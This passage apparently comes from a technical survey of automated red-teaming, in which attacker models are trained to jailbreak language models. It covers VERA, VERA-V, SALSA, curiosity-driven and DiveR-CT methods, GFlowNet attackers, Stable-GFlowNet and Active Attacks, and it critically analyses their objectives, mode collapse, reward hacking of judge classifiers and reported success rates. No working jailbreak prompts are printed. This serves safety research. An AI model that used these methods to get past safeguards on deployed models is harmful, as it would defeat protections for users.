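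On Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more than the other targets, VERA's success rate was about a third of GCG's. Lochab and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training combined with VERA's lack of access to the model's internals. Flat gradients would also lower VERA's success rate, especially on a target that refuses nearly everything.

All eight targets date from 2023 or early 2024, so the experiments do not show whether this procedure would find any successful attacks against the models companies deploy in late 2026. The two sets of results on Llama 2, which come closest to a hard test, are also the weakest.

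The distributions that VERA learns also seem to depend on the target model. Prompts developed against Llama-2-7B worked on Vicuna-7B 62.8% of the time, but none of those developed against Gemini Pro worked on either Llama 2 model. A sample of one model's jailbreaks can thus be a poor guide to which prompts work on a stricter model.

To measure variety, Lochab and colleagues took 50 behaviours, generated 100 prompts for each against Vicuna-7B, and calculated how much wording each prompt shared with the others for the same behaviour. This measure, self-BLEU, was substantially lower for VERA than for GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, meaning more varied wording, though not necessarily more kinds of attack. Both rivals work by editing a stock of templates, so they are easy to beat on this measure. The comparison that would isolate the effect of training is with the untrained attacker, whose prompts may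 well be more varied still, and it is missing. (In a race against the clock, VERA also produced at least 2.5 times as many successful prompts as either rival.)

Further experiments changed one part of VERA at a time. The full method succeeded on 94% of behaviours in these experiments. An untrained attacker that wrote the same number of prompts, with the judge choosing the best, succeeded on 48.5%, so training roughly doubled the rate. Replacing the judge with one built on GPT-4o mini, whose scores were noisier, lowered the full method's rate to 83%. The rate was 90% with Mistral-7B as the attacker and 85% with Llama-3-8B. Because of the expense, Lochab and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences may be chance.

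The penalty for drifting from the prior also affected the success rate, which was 76.5% without the penalty and 90%, 94% and 87.5% with weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Lochab and colleagues attribute the lower rate without the penalty to mode collapse, in which the attacker repeats a few similar prompts. That is plausible, but they measured only success in this comparison, and higher success is weak evidence of greater variety.

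### Does VERA describe the whole set?

Lochab and colleagues say that VERA offers a comprehensive view of a model's vulnerabilities. Learning the posterior would come close to justifying this claim, at least for one behaviour and one prior, but it is much less clear whether VERA's attacker does learn it.

VERA stops training at the first success. If one of the first 32 prompts works, VERA returns it before making any updates, and the "learned" distribution is the prior. This can't be unusual, since the untrained attacker found a working prompt for nearly half the behaviours. On harder behaviours, the attacker trains only until it produces one success. The same stopping rule makes PAIR's prompts a poor sample. VERA uses the rule because attackers degenerated when training continued. If maximising the bound led to the posterior in practice, more training should have brought the attacker closer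 to it.

Each behaviour also needs its own attacker, so covering all 400 HarmBench behaviours takes 400 training runs and yields 400 separate distributions. No single distribution shows which kinds of attack work across behaviours, although someone could find out by comparing samples from all 400.

The penalty weight changes what the attacker learns. For the main experiments, Lochab and colleagues set it to 0.8, but the bound derived from Bayes' rule has a weight of exactly 1. Dymetman gives the general result: maximising a reward r(x) minus β times KL(q ‖ π) amounts to matching the distribution proportional to π(x) exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is log p(x), this becomes

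π(x) p(x)^(1/β)

A weight below 1 therefore exaggerates differences in success. In the example, a weight of 0.8 changes the shares of plain requests, role-play and encoded text from 25%, 50% and 25% to 12%, 51% and 37%, and an attacker that matched these shares would succeed on 44% of tries. With a weight of 0.4, the shares become 0.1%, 17% and 83%, and the attacker would succeed on 78% of tries. Anyone who took these last shares as a breakdown of the model's weaknesses would miss plain requests almost completely. The experiments tested different weights but never 1, the only value that targets the posterior.

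It is also not entirely clear which reward VERA uses, and the choice greatly changes the target distribution. Its equations use the logarithm of the judge's score, but an appendix table comparing it with reinforcement learning lists the score itself. Using the score itself would make the target π(x) exp(score/β). With a weight of 0.8, and p(x) as the average score, the shares in the example would be 86%, 11% and 3%, barely different from the prior, and the success rate would be under 6%.

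### Missed modes

VERA minimises the reverse KL, KL(q ‖ posterior). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this direction penalises a model only where it places probability. The reverse KL tends to be mode-seeking, meaning the model can settle on one region of high probability (a mode), such as one successful style of attack, and ignore the rest. The forward KL, KL(posterior ‖ q), penalises a model for every region of the target distribution that it leaves out.

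If an attacker leaves out a part of the posterior with total probability m and matches the rest in proportion, its reverse KL is −log(1 − m). In the example, leaving out encoded text (m = 0.25) lowers the ELBO from −3.32 to −3.61, which is still far better than the untrained attacker's −4.29. The attacker would then never write the prompts that succeed 90% of the time. Leaving out a mode with 1% of the posterior lowers the ELBO by only 0.01, which would be too small to detect given the noise from training on 32 prompts at a time. The forward KL would be infinite in both cases.

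The missing 1% could be the most dangerous kind of failure, because the bound accounts for severity only to the extent that the judge's score reflects it.

An attacker trained with the reverse KL can still cover every mode if it can represent the posterior and trains for long enough, because the posterior has the highest ELBO of any distribution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that mode collapse has a more basic cause than the choice between a mode-seeking and a mass-covering KL. The reward, the starting model and the penalty weight fix the target distribution, which is often narrow. The ratio of two answers' probabilities in the target grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, and grows faster when the weight is small. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay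 as they were in the starting model, whatever the weight. A perfectly trained VERA attacker would therefore seldom write a jailbreak that the untrained model seldom wrote, even if that jailbreak always worked.

The reverse KL causes problems when the model cannot represent its target. Dymetman built an example small enough to calculate exactly. Each text has three tokens from a vocabulary of three, so there are 27 possible texts. The nine whose first and last tokens match count as successes. The trained model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot learn the rule in general.

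With a weight of 0.2 on the penalty, the model put 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat one token three times. The six other successful texts, which hold about 49% of the filtered model's probability, had almost disappeared. With a weight of 0.1, a single text got 97%. Minimising the forward KL within the same family of models produced a model much closer to the filtered one, but only 39% of its output was successful, compared with 35% before training.

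A real attacker model is far more flexible than this one, but Dymetman argues that the same asymmetry holds for large models, because memorising one successful text is easy, while spreading probability correctly over all successful texts requires coordinated choices at every token. He offers this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The prediction fits the degeneration that Lochab and colleagues saw when they trained for longer, although they do not describe it in enough detail to tell whether the cause was the same.

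VERA doesn't use the forward KL. The usual reason for avoiding it is that it requires samples from the target distribution, which are generally unavailable, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains in the context of training models to reason.

If a model is easy to jailbreak, a researcher can sample from the posterior directly by having the untrained attacker write many prompts, sending each one to the target once, and keeping those that succeed. The sample is exact apart from the judge's errors. At the example's success rate of 3.6%, 10,000 prompts would give about 360 successes, enough to compare the shares of the main families with those in a trained attacker's output. Lochab and colleagues did not run this comparison, so nobody knows how closely VERA's distribution matches the posterior, even on Vicuna-7B, where the test would have needed few queries. Against a target that only one prompt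 in a million gets past, where a trained attacker would be most useful, the same check would need hundreds of millions of queries.

### From text to images

*VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, extended the method to models that accept images. The attacker writes two linked texts. Software turns one into lettering inside a picture, and an image generator draws a picture from the other. The bound has the same three terms, with the pair of texts in place of x. Learning them as a pair matters because a harmless-looking text may succeed only with a particular picture, and two separately trained attackers could not learn that connection.

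VERA-V did well against somewhat newer targets. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 67.75% of 200 HarmBench behaviours, averaged over two judges, while the best of three earlier attacks succeeded on 14.0%. Its lead was smaller on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 72% to 53%.

There is also better evidence for VERA-V that training helps. Against GPT-4o mini, VERA-V succeeded on 66% of 50 behaviours, while an untrained attacker with at least as many attempts succeeded on 8%. With a fixed budget of 40 prompts, the success rate was 36% for batches of two and 80% for batches of eight, because gradient estimates from two prompts are very noisy.

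VERA-V has most of the same gaps as a description of the target's weaknesses. It stops at the first success in the main experiments, trains one attacker per behaviour and uses a penalty weight of 0.4, even further from 1. Liao and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 and got success rates of 62%, 80%, 72% and 68%. They too chose the weight by success rate, and they never tried 1, the weight that targets the posterior.

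To test variety, they trained the attacker for five steps, froze it and drew 100 prompts per behaviour. About 70% of the prompts worked. Self-BLEU was about 0.44, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. They take this to show that the attacker had not collapsed, but they had no other method to compare it with, since earlier image attacks produce one attack at a time or follow fixed templates. The untrained attacker would have served as a baseline here too.

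VERA-V also fixes much of the attack in advance. Every attempt uses the same arrangement of pictures and the same accompanying text, and the attacker's instruction includes a randomly chosen handwritten example. The success rate ranged from 34% to 80% depending on the types of picture in the arrangement, a wider range than changing the penalty weight produced. The attacker therefore learns a distribution over variations on one human design, which does not cover other ways of attacking a model through images.

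### Other routes to a posterior

Some methods train one attacker for many behaviours. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues train a model to take a desired behaviour as input and sample from the posterior over prompts for it. They first fit a reverse model, which predicts the prompt from the response, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability that the target produces the behaviour. The reverse model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a general attack instruction. It also provides a different prior, because it reflects which prompts usually go with a response rather than which ones an attacker would think of.

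*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) generates attacks without running a search for each prompt. It defines a posterior in which each prompt's probability is proportional to its expected reward from the target, much like attackers trained with GFlowNets, a method for learning to sample in proportion to a reward. It samples from this posterior using a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write from left to right and can therefore start with a harmful response and fill in a prompt that could have come before it. The diffusion model is pretrained on general text, so its samples match the posterior for a particular target more closely when that target's behaviour resembles the pretraining text.

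*SALSA*, from November 2026, applies variational inference to suffixes like those GCG produces. It fits a variational autoencoder to 1,686 suffixes that had already worked. An encoder network compresses each suffix into a set of numbers, and a decoder network learns to reconstruct the suffix from those numbers. A penalty keeps the numbers close to a standard bell curve. To make a new suffix, SALSA draws random numbers from that curve and runs the decoder on them.

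Training again maximises an evidence lower bound, but averages over the collected suffixes instead of the attacker's own output. This corresponds to the forward KL, which penalises the generator for every suffix in the collection that it fails to cover. However, the collection is a poor substitute for the posterior. GCG produced all of the suffixes by attacking three small open models, and about three quarters came from attacks on one of them. A generator that matched the collection perfectly would reproduce GCG's biases as well as the models' weaknesses.

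*SALSA* reports that at least one of 100 suffixes worked on 96% of requests to Llama-2-13B. The rate falls to 84% with 50 suffixes, 48% with 15 and 5% with one. *SALSA* presents this decline as evidence that its suffixes are varied, since a generator that kept producing the same few reliable suffixes would still do well with few tries. The figures partly support this. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance, 15 tries would succeed 54% of the time and 50 tries 92%, fairly close to the reported rates, so different suffixes must often break different requests. But suffixes that all exploit one weakness in slightly different ways could produce the same results.

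*SALSA* also gives a mathematical reason to expect generated suffixes to work. Their average success rate can differ from the collection's by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. This inequality is correct but gives little assurance here, because the collection is a finite list and any suffix not on it counts fully towards the distance. If 95% of the generator's suffixes are new, the distance is at least 0.95, and the inequality allows almost any success rate. In its discussion of limitations, *SALSA* accordingly treats the results as a lower bound on the vulnerability that the approach can expose, and does not claim to have characterised the full set of successful suffixes.

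## Why do trained attackers repeat themselves, and how is that prevented?

Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning often end up writing the same few prompts over and over, a problem called mode collapse. In an early case, the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 used the same word in most of its questions. To prevent this, researchers have tried rewarding the attacker for novelty, training it to match a whole distribution of attacks instead of maximizing reward, and retraining the target model during the attacker's training so that old attacks stop working.

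### Why maximising reward leads to repetition

In the simplest training scheme, the judge's score for the target's reply is the reward r(x) for prompt x. Training adjusts the attacker's probabilities q(x) to make the average reward as large as possible:

average reward = Σ q(x) r(x)

Moving probability from a prompt that scores 0.98 to one that scores 0.99 raises this sum. The best possible attacker therefore writes only the top-scoring prompt, even if a thousand others are nearly as good. If several prompts tie for the top score, writing just one of them is as good as writing any mixture.

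Training tends to break such ties. Suppose an attacker chooses among three prompts. A and B always succeed, C never does, and the attacker starts with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 97%. On average, REINFORCE changes each prompt's logit (the number that determines its probability) in proportion to the prompt's probability q(x) times the gap between its reward r(x) and the average reward. A starts twice as likely as B, so its logit grows twice as fast, which increases the ratio between their probabilities. When the attacker's success rate reaches 99%, it writes A about 50 times as often as B.

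*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in red teaming. Once the attacker finds a few prompts that work, training reinforces them, and the objective doesn't reward the attacker for looking for others.

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used REINFORCE to train an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and the attacker ended up writing nearly identical prompts. About 98% of them succeeded on that model and 91% on Mistral-7B, but none succeeded on nine other models. Rates this extreme make sense if the attacker has essentially one prompt, because that prompt either works on a given model or doesn't.

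Two simple fixes for repetition help only partly. Hong and colleagues had an attacker add a few words to truncated film reviews so that the language model GPT-2 would continue them with toxic text. Penalizing the attacker more heavily for drifting from its starting model made the prompts more varied, but fewer of them worked because the starting model was a poor attacker. Training at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random, also increased variety, but much less than the researchers' own method did.

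### Rewarding novelty

That method, curiosity-driven red teaming, changes the attacker's reward to

r(x) − β log[q(x)/π(x)] − λ₁ log q(x) + λ₂ W(x) + λ₃ M(x)

where π is the prior, as before. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from it. The third, an entropy bonus, is larger for prompts that the attacker seldom writes. W and M compare x with every prompt the attacker has written since training began. W falls as x shares more sequences of words with them. M falls as x gets closer to them in meaning, according to an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers.

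W and M discourage repetition by reducing a prompt's reward each time it recurs. The entropy bonus does not depend on past prompts, so an attacker that picks at random from twenty old ones can keep earning it indefinitely. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the entropy bonus alone left the variety of wording unchanged, and all three terms together produced the most variety.

Against GPT-2, the curious attacker provoked toxic text about as often as the ordinary one but used much more varied prompts. Against GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often, presumably because exploring led it to prompts the ordinary attacker never found.

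The weights on novelty need tuning, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. If they are too high, the attacker writes new prompts that don't work, and if they are too low, it goes back to repeating itself. Teams that later used the method as a baseline found it fragile. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2b-it, none of the method's prompts succeeded. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran it three times against the newer gemma-3-4b-it, which blocked 33.3% of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Those figures imply that nearly all the prompts succeeded in two of the runs and nearly all failed in the third. Both teams were promoting rival methods, so they may not have tuned the weights as carefully as the inventors would have.

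Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, found a flaw in the novelty reward for meaning. The reward depends on a prompt's average similarity to the entire history, which hardly changes once the history is long. Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts. A typical new prompt has an average similarity of 0.5 to them, and one odd prompt has only 0.1. If the attacker repeats the odd prompt 1,000 times, its average similarity rises only to 0.18, so it still earns a much higher novelty reward than a typical new prompt. The researchers saw this in practice when the curious attacker drifted in one direction and repeated outliers.

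DiveR-CT compares each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. After 16 repetitions, even an unusual prompt reaches the maximum similarity of 1 and earns no more novelty reward than any other exact repeat. DiveR-CT also trains the attacker to maximise novelty while keeping its average success score above a chosen threshold, instead of maximising success. The weight on success rises when the average is below the threshold and falls when it is above, so the right weight doesn't have to be guessed in advance.

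These are some of the results against GPT2-alpaca. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts.

| Attacker | Prompts that succeed | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity-driven, less weight on success | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
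| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from adding a novelty reward. At the higher success rate, DiveR-CT's attacks are clearly more varied in wording than those of the curiosity method, but the difference in variety of meaning is within the variation between runs. DiveR-CT's adjustable weight matters more on harder targets. Against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity method's attacks stayed varied but their success rate fell steeply, while DiveR-CT stayed close to the target rate that Zhao and colleagues set.

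Neither method trains the attacker toward a fixed distribution. The reward for a prompt depends on everything the attacker has written before, so it changes throughout training. If a fifth of the final attacker's successes are role-plays, that doesn't mean role-play accounts for a fifth of any definable set of jailbreaks. Novelty rewards can help find more weaknesses, but not measure how common each one is.

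### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should generate it twice as often but still generate the other.

Lee and colleagues brought this approach to red teaming. Their attacker was a version of GPT-2 that had first learned to imitate 3,003 harmful requests. Unlike VERA, which trains a separate attacker for each behaviour, they trained one attacker per target model and let it choose what to ask for as well as how to ask. The reward for a prompt is

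R(x) = g(x)^(1/β) × π(x)^(1/γ)

Here g(x) is the judge's score, averaged on a logarithmic scale over five replies from the target. The constants β and γ are called temperatures. Lowering β strengthens the preference for prompts with the highest scores, while lowering γ strengthens the preference for prompts to which the starting model assigns high probability. If γ is too low, the attacker writes fluent sentences that don't elicit harmful replies.

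To make q(x) proportional to R(x), training minimises the trajectory balance loss:

L(x) = (log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

Z is a single number that training adjusts along with the attacker. If the loss is zero for every prompt x, then q(x) = R(x)/Z, and since probabilities sum to one, Z must equal the sum of all the rewards. Training can therefore learn this sum without computing it directly.

If the reward in the earlier example with three families of prompts is prior times success rate, the correct attacker samples from the posterior and Z is 0.036. But an attacker that writes only encoded text, and has learned that family's reward of 0.009 as its Z, also has zero loss on everything it writes. The loss reveals this mistake only if training includes a prompt that the attacker no longer writes.

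Lee and colleagues therefore take about half of the training prompts from a replay buffer, which stores prompts from earlier in training. The current attacker generates the rest, sometimes at a randomly chosen sampling temperature. If the attacker has nearly stopped writing role-plays and one is drawn from the buffer, the loss is very large, and training raises the probability of that role-play again.

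A buffer can only bring back prompts the attacker has already found. Zhao and colleagues object that the GFlowNet objective doesn't reward searching for new kinds of prompt, so the method depends on its starting set of harmful requests. This objection seems fair. Raising the temperature adds some exploration, but it mostly produces variations on prompts the attacker already generates.

### The same target as the variational posterior

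If both temperatures are 1 and the judge's score is treated as the chance of success, R(x) becomes π(x)p(x), so the target is the posterior that VERA is also designed to learn. Other values of β change the target in the same way as VERA's penalty weight. Yun and colleagues start from the ordinary objective of reward minus a penalty for drift and use its exact solution as the GFlowNet's reward.

The updates are closely related too. For prompts that the attacker has just written, the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss is

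2 E_q[(log q(x) − log R(x)) ∇log q(x)]

since Z's contribution averages to zero. With R = πp, this is −2 times the gradient that VERA follows, so lowering the loss and raising VERA's bound move the attacker in the same direction.

The two methods differ mainly in how they explore. VERA's formula holds only for prompts drawn from the current attacker, whereas the GFlowNet loss is valid for prompts from any source. Once VERA's attacker stops producing a kind of prompt, therefore, nothing brings it back. VERA also stops at its first success, while Lee and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps.

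Attackers trained toward the same target distribution share its faults. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the judge's score to the tenth power. If we treat the success rate as the score in the three-family example, encoded text would then take up more than 99.999% of the distribution, so a perfectly trained attacker would look just like a collapsed one. The problem is smaller if all the successful prompts score close to 1.

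The prior can narrow the distribution even when success rates are equal. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts that all score near the maximum with the judge. The starting model gives one of them a log probability of about −26 and another about −88. With γ at 1, the attacker should write the first more than 10²⁴ times as often as the second. (Long prompts are individually less probable but also more numerous, so as a group they lose less than this comparison suggests.)

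### The second stage

Against targets with safety training, Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet attacker wrote varied prompts that rarely worked. Only 11.6% succeeded against Gemma-2b-it. They suspect that rewards were too rare for the attacker to learn from. When they tried values of β between 0.01 and 1, the attacker either succeeded often with similar prompts or wrote varied prompts that mostly failed.

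They solve this with a second stage, which they call smoothing. They keep the prompts from the first stage that meet a minimum judge score and a minimum probability under the starting model. They then reset the attacker to its starting point and train it to imitate these prompts, giving each one equal weight. The three prompts in the example above all meet both minimums, so the factor of 10²⁴ disappears.

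Smoothing raised the success rate on Gemma-2b-it from 11.6% to 85.2% and worked for a wide range of β. The prompts also worked on models the attacker had never queried, with success rates between 23% and 77% on ten of them. Another attacker, trained against Llama-2-7b-chat, succeeded with about 65% of its prompts on GPT-4o. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the two stages with newer small models and raised the success rate from 8% to 79%. The prompts became only slightly more varied, with their average similarity falling from 0.62 to 0.54.

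The drawback of smoothing is that the final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward, so the theory behind the first stage doesn't describe its output. How often it produces a given attack depends on which prompts the first stage happened to collect. It is still a good source of varied attacks.

### Prompts that fool the judge

An attacker can also get stuck on prompts that score well without drawing harmful replies. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. Lee and colleagues saw it when they attacked Llama-2-7b-chat and used a small hate-speech classifier to judge the replies. The attacker learned to ask for violence against various groups, some of them imaginary. Llama 2 refused, but the classifier scored four of these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, perhaps because they repeated some of the hostile wording. Llama Guard, a larger safety classifier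 from Meta, scored the same replies at most 0.02.

This casts doubt on Hong and colleagues' earlier report of 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from the same Llama 2 model. In the four examples in their main text, the model answers an innocent question with a confused but harmless refusal, and the classifier rates these replies as 51% to 94% likely to be toxic. The classifier therefore mislabeled at least some of the 196 replies.

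Aiming for a threshold instead of a maximum reduces the incentive to exploit such errors. Zhao and colleagues rescored prompts with a second classifier that was not used in training. The success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning dropped sharply, while DiveR-CT's dropped less. But the second classifier was built to detect hate speech in Danish, so this is weak evidence about English text.

Gibberish is a worse problem for a GFlowNet. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, note that safety classifiers often give meaningless strings a score of 0.2 or 0.3, much higher than the score for a clear refusal. They treat gibberish as a trap that training falls into before it reaches the ideal solution, but without some control on fluency, the ideal solution is probably mostly gibberish too. If there are a million meaningless strings with a reward of 0.2 for every readable prompt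 with a reward of 1, an attacker that samples in exact proportion to reward will write a readable prompt about once in 200,000 tries. In their experiments without a fluency control, neither the original GFlowNet loss nor their own version found a single successful attack.

### Stable-GFlowNet

Lee and colleagues control fluency by multiplying the reward by the prior. Stable-GFlowNet, which Kwon and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses a cutoff instead. It averages the log probabilities of a prompt's seven least probable tokens under a reference model. A prompt whose average is below the cutoff gets no reward, and above the cutoff fluency has no effect on the reward. Using a fixed number of tokens avoids penalising long prompts, and averaging over seven allows for a rare word or a name.

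The cutoff also changes the distribution the attacker is trained to match. Including the prior in the reward makes the attacker favour prompts that the starting model would probably write, whereas a cutoff gives all sufficiently fluent prompts the same starting weight. Kwon and colleagues see the prior as a distortion because it keeps the attacker close to the starting model's usual output. Their view is reasonable when the goal is to find unusual attacks, but the shares in the resulting distribution don't indicate which jailbreaks anyone is likely to encounter, because no real attacker chooses evenly among all fluent texts.

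Their second change removes Z. Until training has found the right value for Z, the trajectory balance loss is off in the same direction for every prompt. If Z is too low, each update tends to raise the probability of whatever is in the batch, including prompts that failed. These errors would cancel over a very large number of the attacker's own prompts, but batches are small. Stable-GFlowNet instead compares prompts in pairs:

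L(x₁, x₂) = (log[q(x₁)/q(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

Z would divide both rewards, so it cancels. In the three-family example, role-play has twice the reward of encoded text, so the loss for that pair is zero when the attacker writes role-play twice as often as encoded text.

Kwon and colleagues prove that this loss has the same ideal solution as the original if every reward is positive and the attacker gives every prompt some probability. In theory, a language model always meets the second condition, but this does little to prevent collapse. Averaged over the attacker's own prompts, the loss is twice the variance of log q(x) − log R(x), which is close to zero when the attacker writes nearly the same prompt every time. The pairwise loss therefore still depends on a replay buffer. Kwon and colleagues draw a third of each batch from this buffer, which promotes variety because it admits only high-scoring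 prompts that differ enough from those already stored.

The third change deals with noisy rewards. The target samples its replies, so the same prompt gets a different reward each time. Stable-GFlowNet ignores any pair of prompts whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.65, because a small difference may be chance. Ignoring these pairs doesn't change the ideal solution as long as the remaining pairs still link all the prompts in chains.

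A toy problem with a known answer gives some direct evidence that the changes help. On a 16-by-16 grid with four equally high peaks and noisy rewards, training with the original loss largely missed one peak, while training with the pairwise loss covered all four.

For the main test, Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker and sent them to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. A prompt counted as a success if the judge's average score over five replies was above 0.5. To count distinct attacks, they grouped successes whose similarity exceeded a chosen threshold. The figures are averages over three trials.

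| Attacker | Prompts that succeed | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO, GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet have almost the same success rate, but the number of distinct attacks they find ranges from 3 to 134. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker used as published, without training on this target, had only about 75 successes, but nearly all of them were distinct. With a budget of 10,000 prompts instead of 1,024, it might well have caught up.

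The GFlowNet in this table produces effective but repetitive attacks, whereas Lee and colleagues' first-stage attacker produced varied but ineffective ones. The targets and settings differ, and both results fit Lee and colleagues' finding that the method swings between these extremes. Kwon and colleagues mention the replay buffer but not the smoothing stage when they describe this baseline, so the gap between 18 and 134 probably overstates the advance over Lee and colleagues' full method.

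Further tests show how much each change contributes.

| Version | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GFlowNet, no control on fluency | 0 |
| GFlowNet, reward multiplied by the prior | 14 |
| GFlowNet with the fluency cutoff | 67 |
| Pairwise loss with the fluency cutoff | 108 |
| The same, ignoring small reward differences | 121 |

The fluency cutoff accounts for the largest gain over the version with the prior. The pairwise loss is not essential. Replacing log Z with the average of the batch gave 106 distinct attacks, and replacing it with the median gave 110. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the advantage of using pairs is that small differences can be screened out.

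The attacker doesn't seem to be exploiting the quirks of one judge. When the team rescored the attacks with ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, Stable-GFlowNet still had a success rate of about 94% and 107 distinct attacks.

The 134 attacks represent fewer than 134 ways of getting past a refusal, because the attacker chooses its own topics and two direct requests for different crimes can count as distinct. Its successful attacks fell into seven of the judge's harm categories, compared with four for the plain GFlowNet, and violent crime was the most common.

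Kwon and colleagues' success rates on models that the attacker hadn't trained against need correcting. They list about 15% on both Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, but 0.18% on Qwen3-4B and 0.51% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. A rate of 0.51% would be only five of 1,024 prompts, yet they also list 90 distinct attacks on gpt-oss-20B. The Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B entries are therefore probably fractions, meaning success rates of about 18% and 51%. Their figure of 66.1% for Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity search, is also doubtful, because elsewhere they count 38 successes among its 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%.

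### Changing the target during training

All of these methods train against a fixed target, so the attacker can keep earning rewards by returning to the same easy weakness. Yun and colleagues found that even GFlowNet attackers settle on a few easy regions. The examples they print from one run are all slightly reworded requests for private information about where someone lives.

Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, removes the easy rewards. The attacker trains as usual for a fixed number of steps, and the prompts that succeed go into a growing collection. They then safety-tune the target on that collection, pairing each prompt with a refusal. They reset the attacker to its starting point, because it would otherwise keep searching around the region it had specialised in. They also empty the replay buffer, because its scores reflect how the target behaved before tuning. Then they begin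 another round against the tuned target.

After five rounds, Active Attacks resets the attacker once more and trains it to imitate the successful prompts from all rounds, much like Lee and colleagues' smoothing stage. The rounds should progress from easy weaknesses to harder ones, because the attacker first finds whatever gives the quickest reward, and once the target refuses that, only less obvious prompts earn a reward. Zhao and colleagues had complained that a GFlowNet has no incentive to look for new kinds of prompt, and Active Attacks adds one without changing the loss.

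About 87% of the final attacker's prompts succeeded against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its attacks covered six of the 11 hazard categories that Llama Guard 2 uses, whereas the printed examples for each earlier method all fall into a single category. The spread across categories grew over the first five rounds and then levelled off. Some of this breadth is questionable, because one of the six printed examples is an ordinary medical question with a normal answer, which the judge had classified under specialised advice.

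The difference is smaller when variety is measured by embedding distance, the more common method. With another judge, Active Attacks had an average distance between prompts of 0.53 and a success rate of 87%, compared with 0.47 and 82% for the GFlowNet. Yun and colleagues consider embedding distance misleading because prompts can be far apart by this measure and still be requests for the same kind of thing. They may be right, but their alternative depends on the judge's list of categories.

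### The original model or a series of altered ones?

From the second round on, Active Attacks looks for weaknesses in tuned versions of the target that nobody uses. A prompt that works on a tuned version may not work on the original. Tuning can also change how a model responds to requests unrelated to the tuning data.

Yun and colleagues' results suggest that this is a minor problem for individual prompts. When they sent the final attackers' prompts to the four original targets, success rates ranged from 77% on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to 98% on Mistral-7B. The average was 89%, compared with 97% for the plain GFlowNet attackers. Most of the prompts therefore expose weaknesses in the original models. Anyone who wants only the prompts that work can test each one on the original model and drop those that fail.

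It is harder to know what the method misses. Safety tuning affects more than the prompts in its training data. After tuning on the plain GFlowNet's prompts, the four targets blocked an average of 72% of the prompts from Active Attacks, compared with 11% before. If tuning after round one has a similar effect, it also fixes weaknesses that the attacker hasn't found yet. The original model still has them, but the attacker no longer earns a reward for finding them in later rounds. The method is most likely to miss weaknesses similar to those found in early rounds.

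The final attacker's output also doesn't show how common each kind of jailbreak is for the original model, because the attacker imitates a pool to which each round adds however many prompts it collected. A researcher could partly recover these proportions by drawing prompts from the final attacker, testing them on the original model, and weighting each success by π(x)/q(x). A prompt that the attacker writes ten times as often as the prior would count for a tenth. With enough samples, the weighted shares approach those of the original model's posterior, and the researcher can use any prior with computable probabilities.

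The same correction would work for the other attackers in this line of research, whatever loss they were trained on. However, the ratio π(x)/q(x) varies enormously between long texts, so a handful of prompts can dominate the result. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of prompt that the attacker never generates.

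## What does a trained attacker save, and what does it cost?

Training an attacker model takes time and many queries, so it makes little sense for someone who wants a single jailbreak. It is worthwhile when the trained model then writes many prompts, each with little further effort. Spreading the one-time effort of training over later uses is called amortisation.

VERA learns an approximate posterior for one behaviour. It can then generate any number of prompts for that behaviour, but it must be retrained for each new behaviour. Other attackers take the harmful request as an input, so they can also generate prompts for requests they weren't trained on.

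### The break-even point

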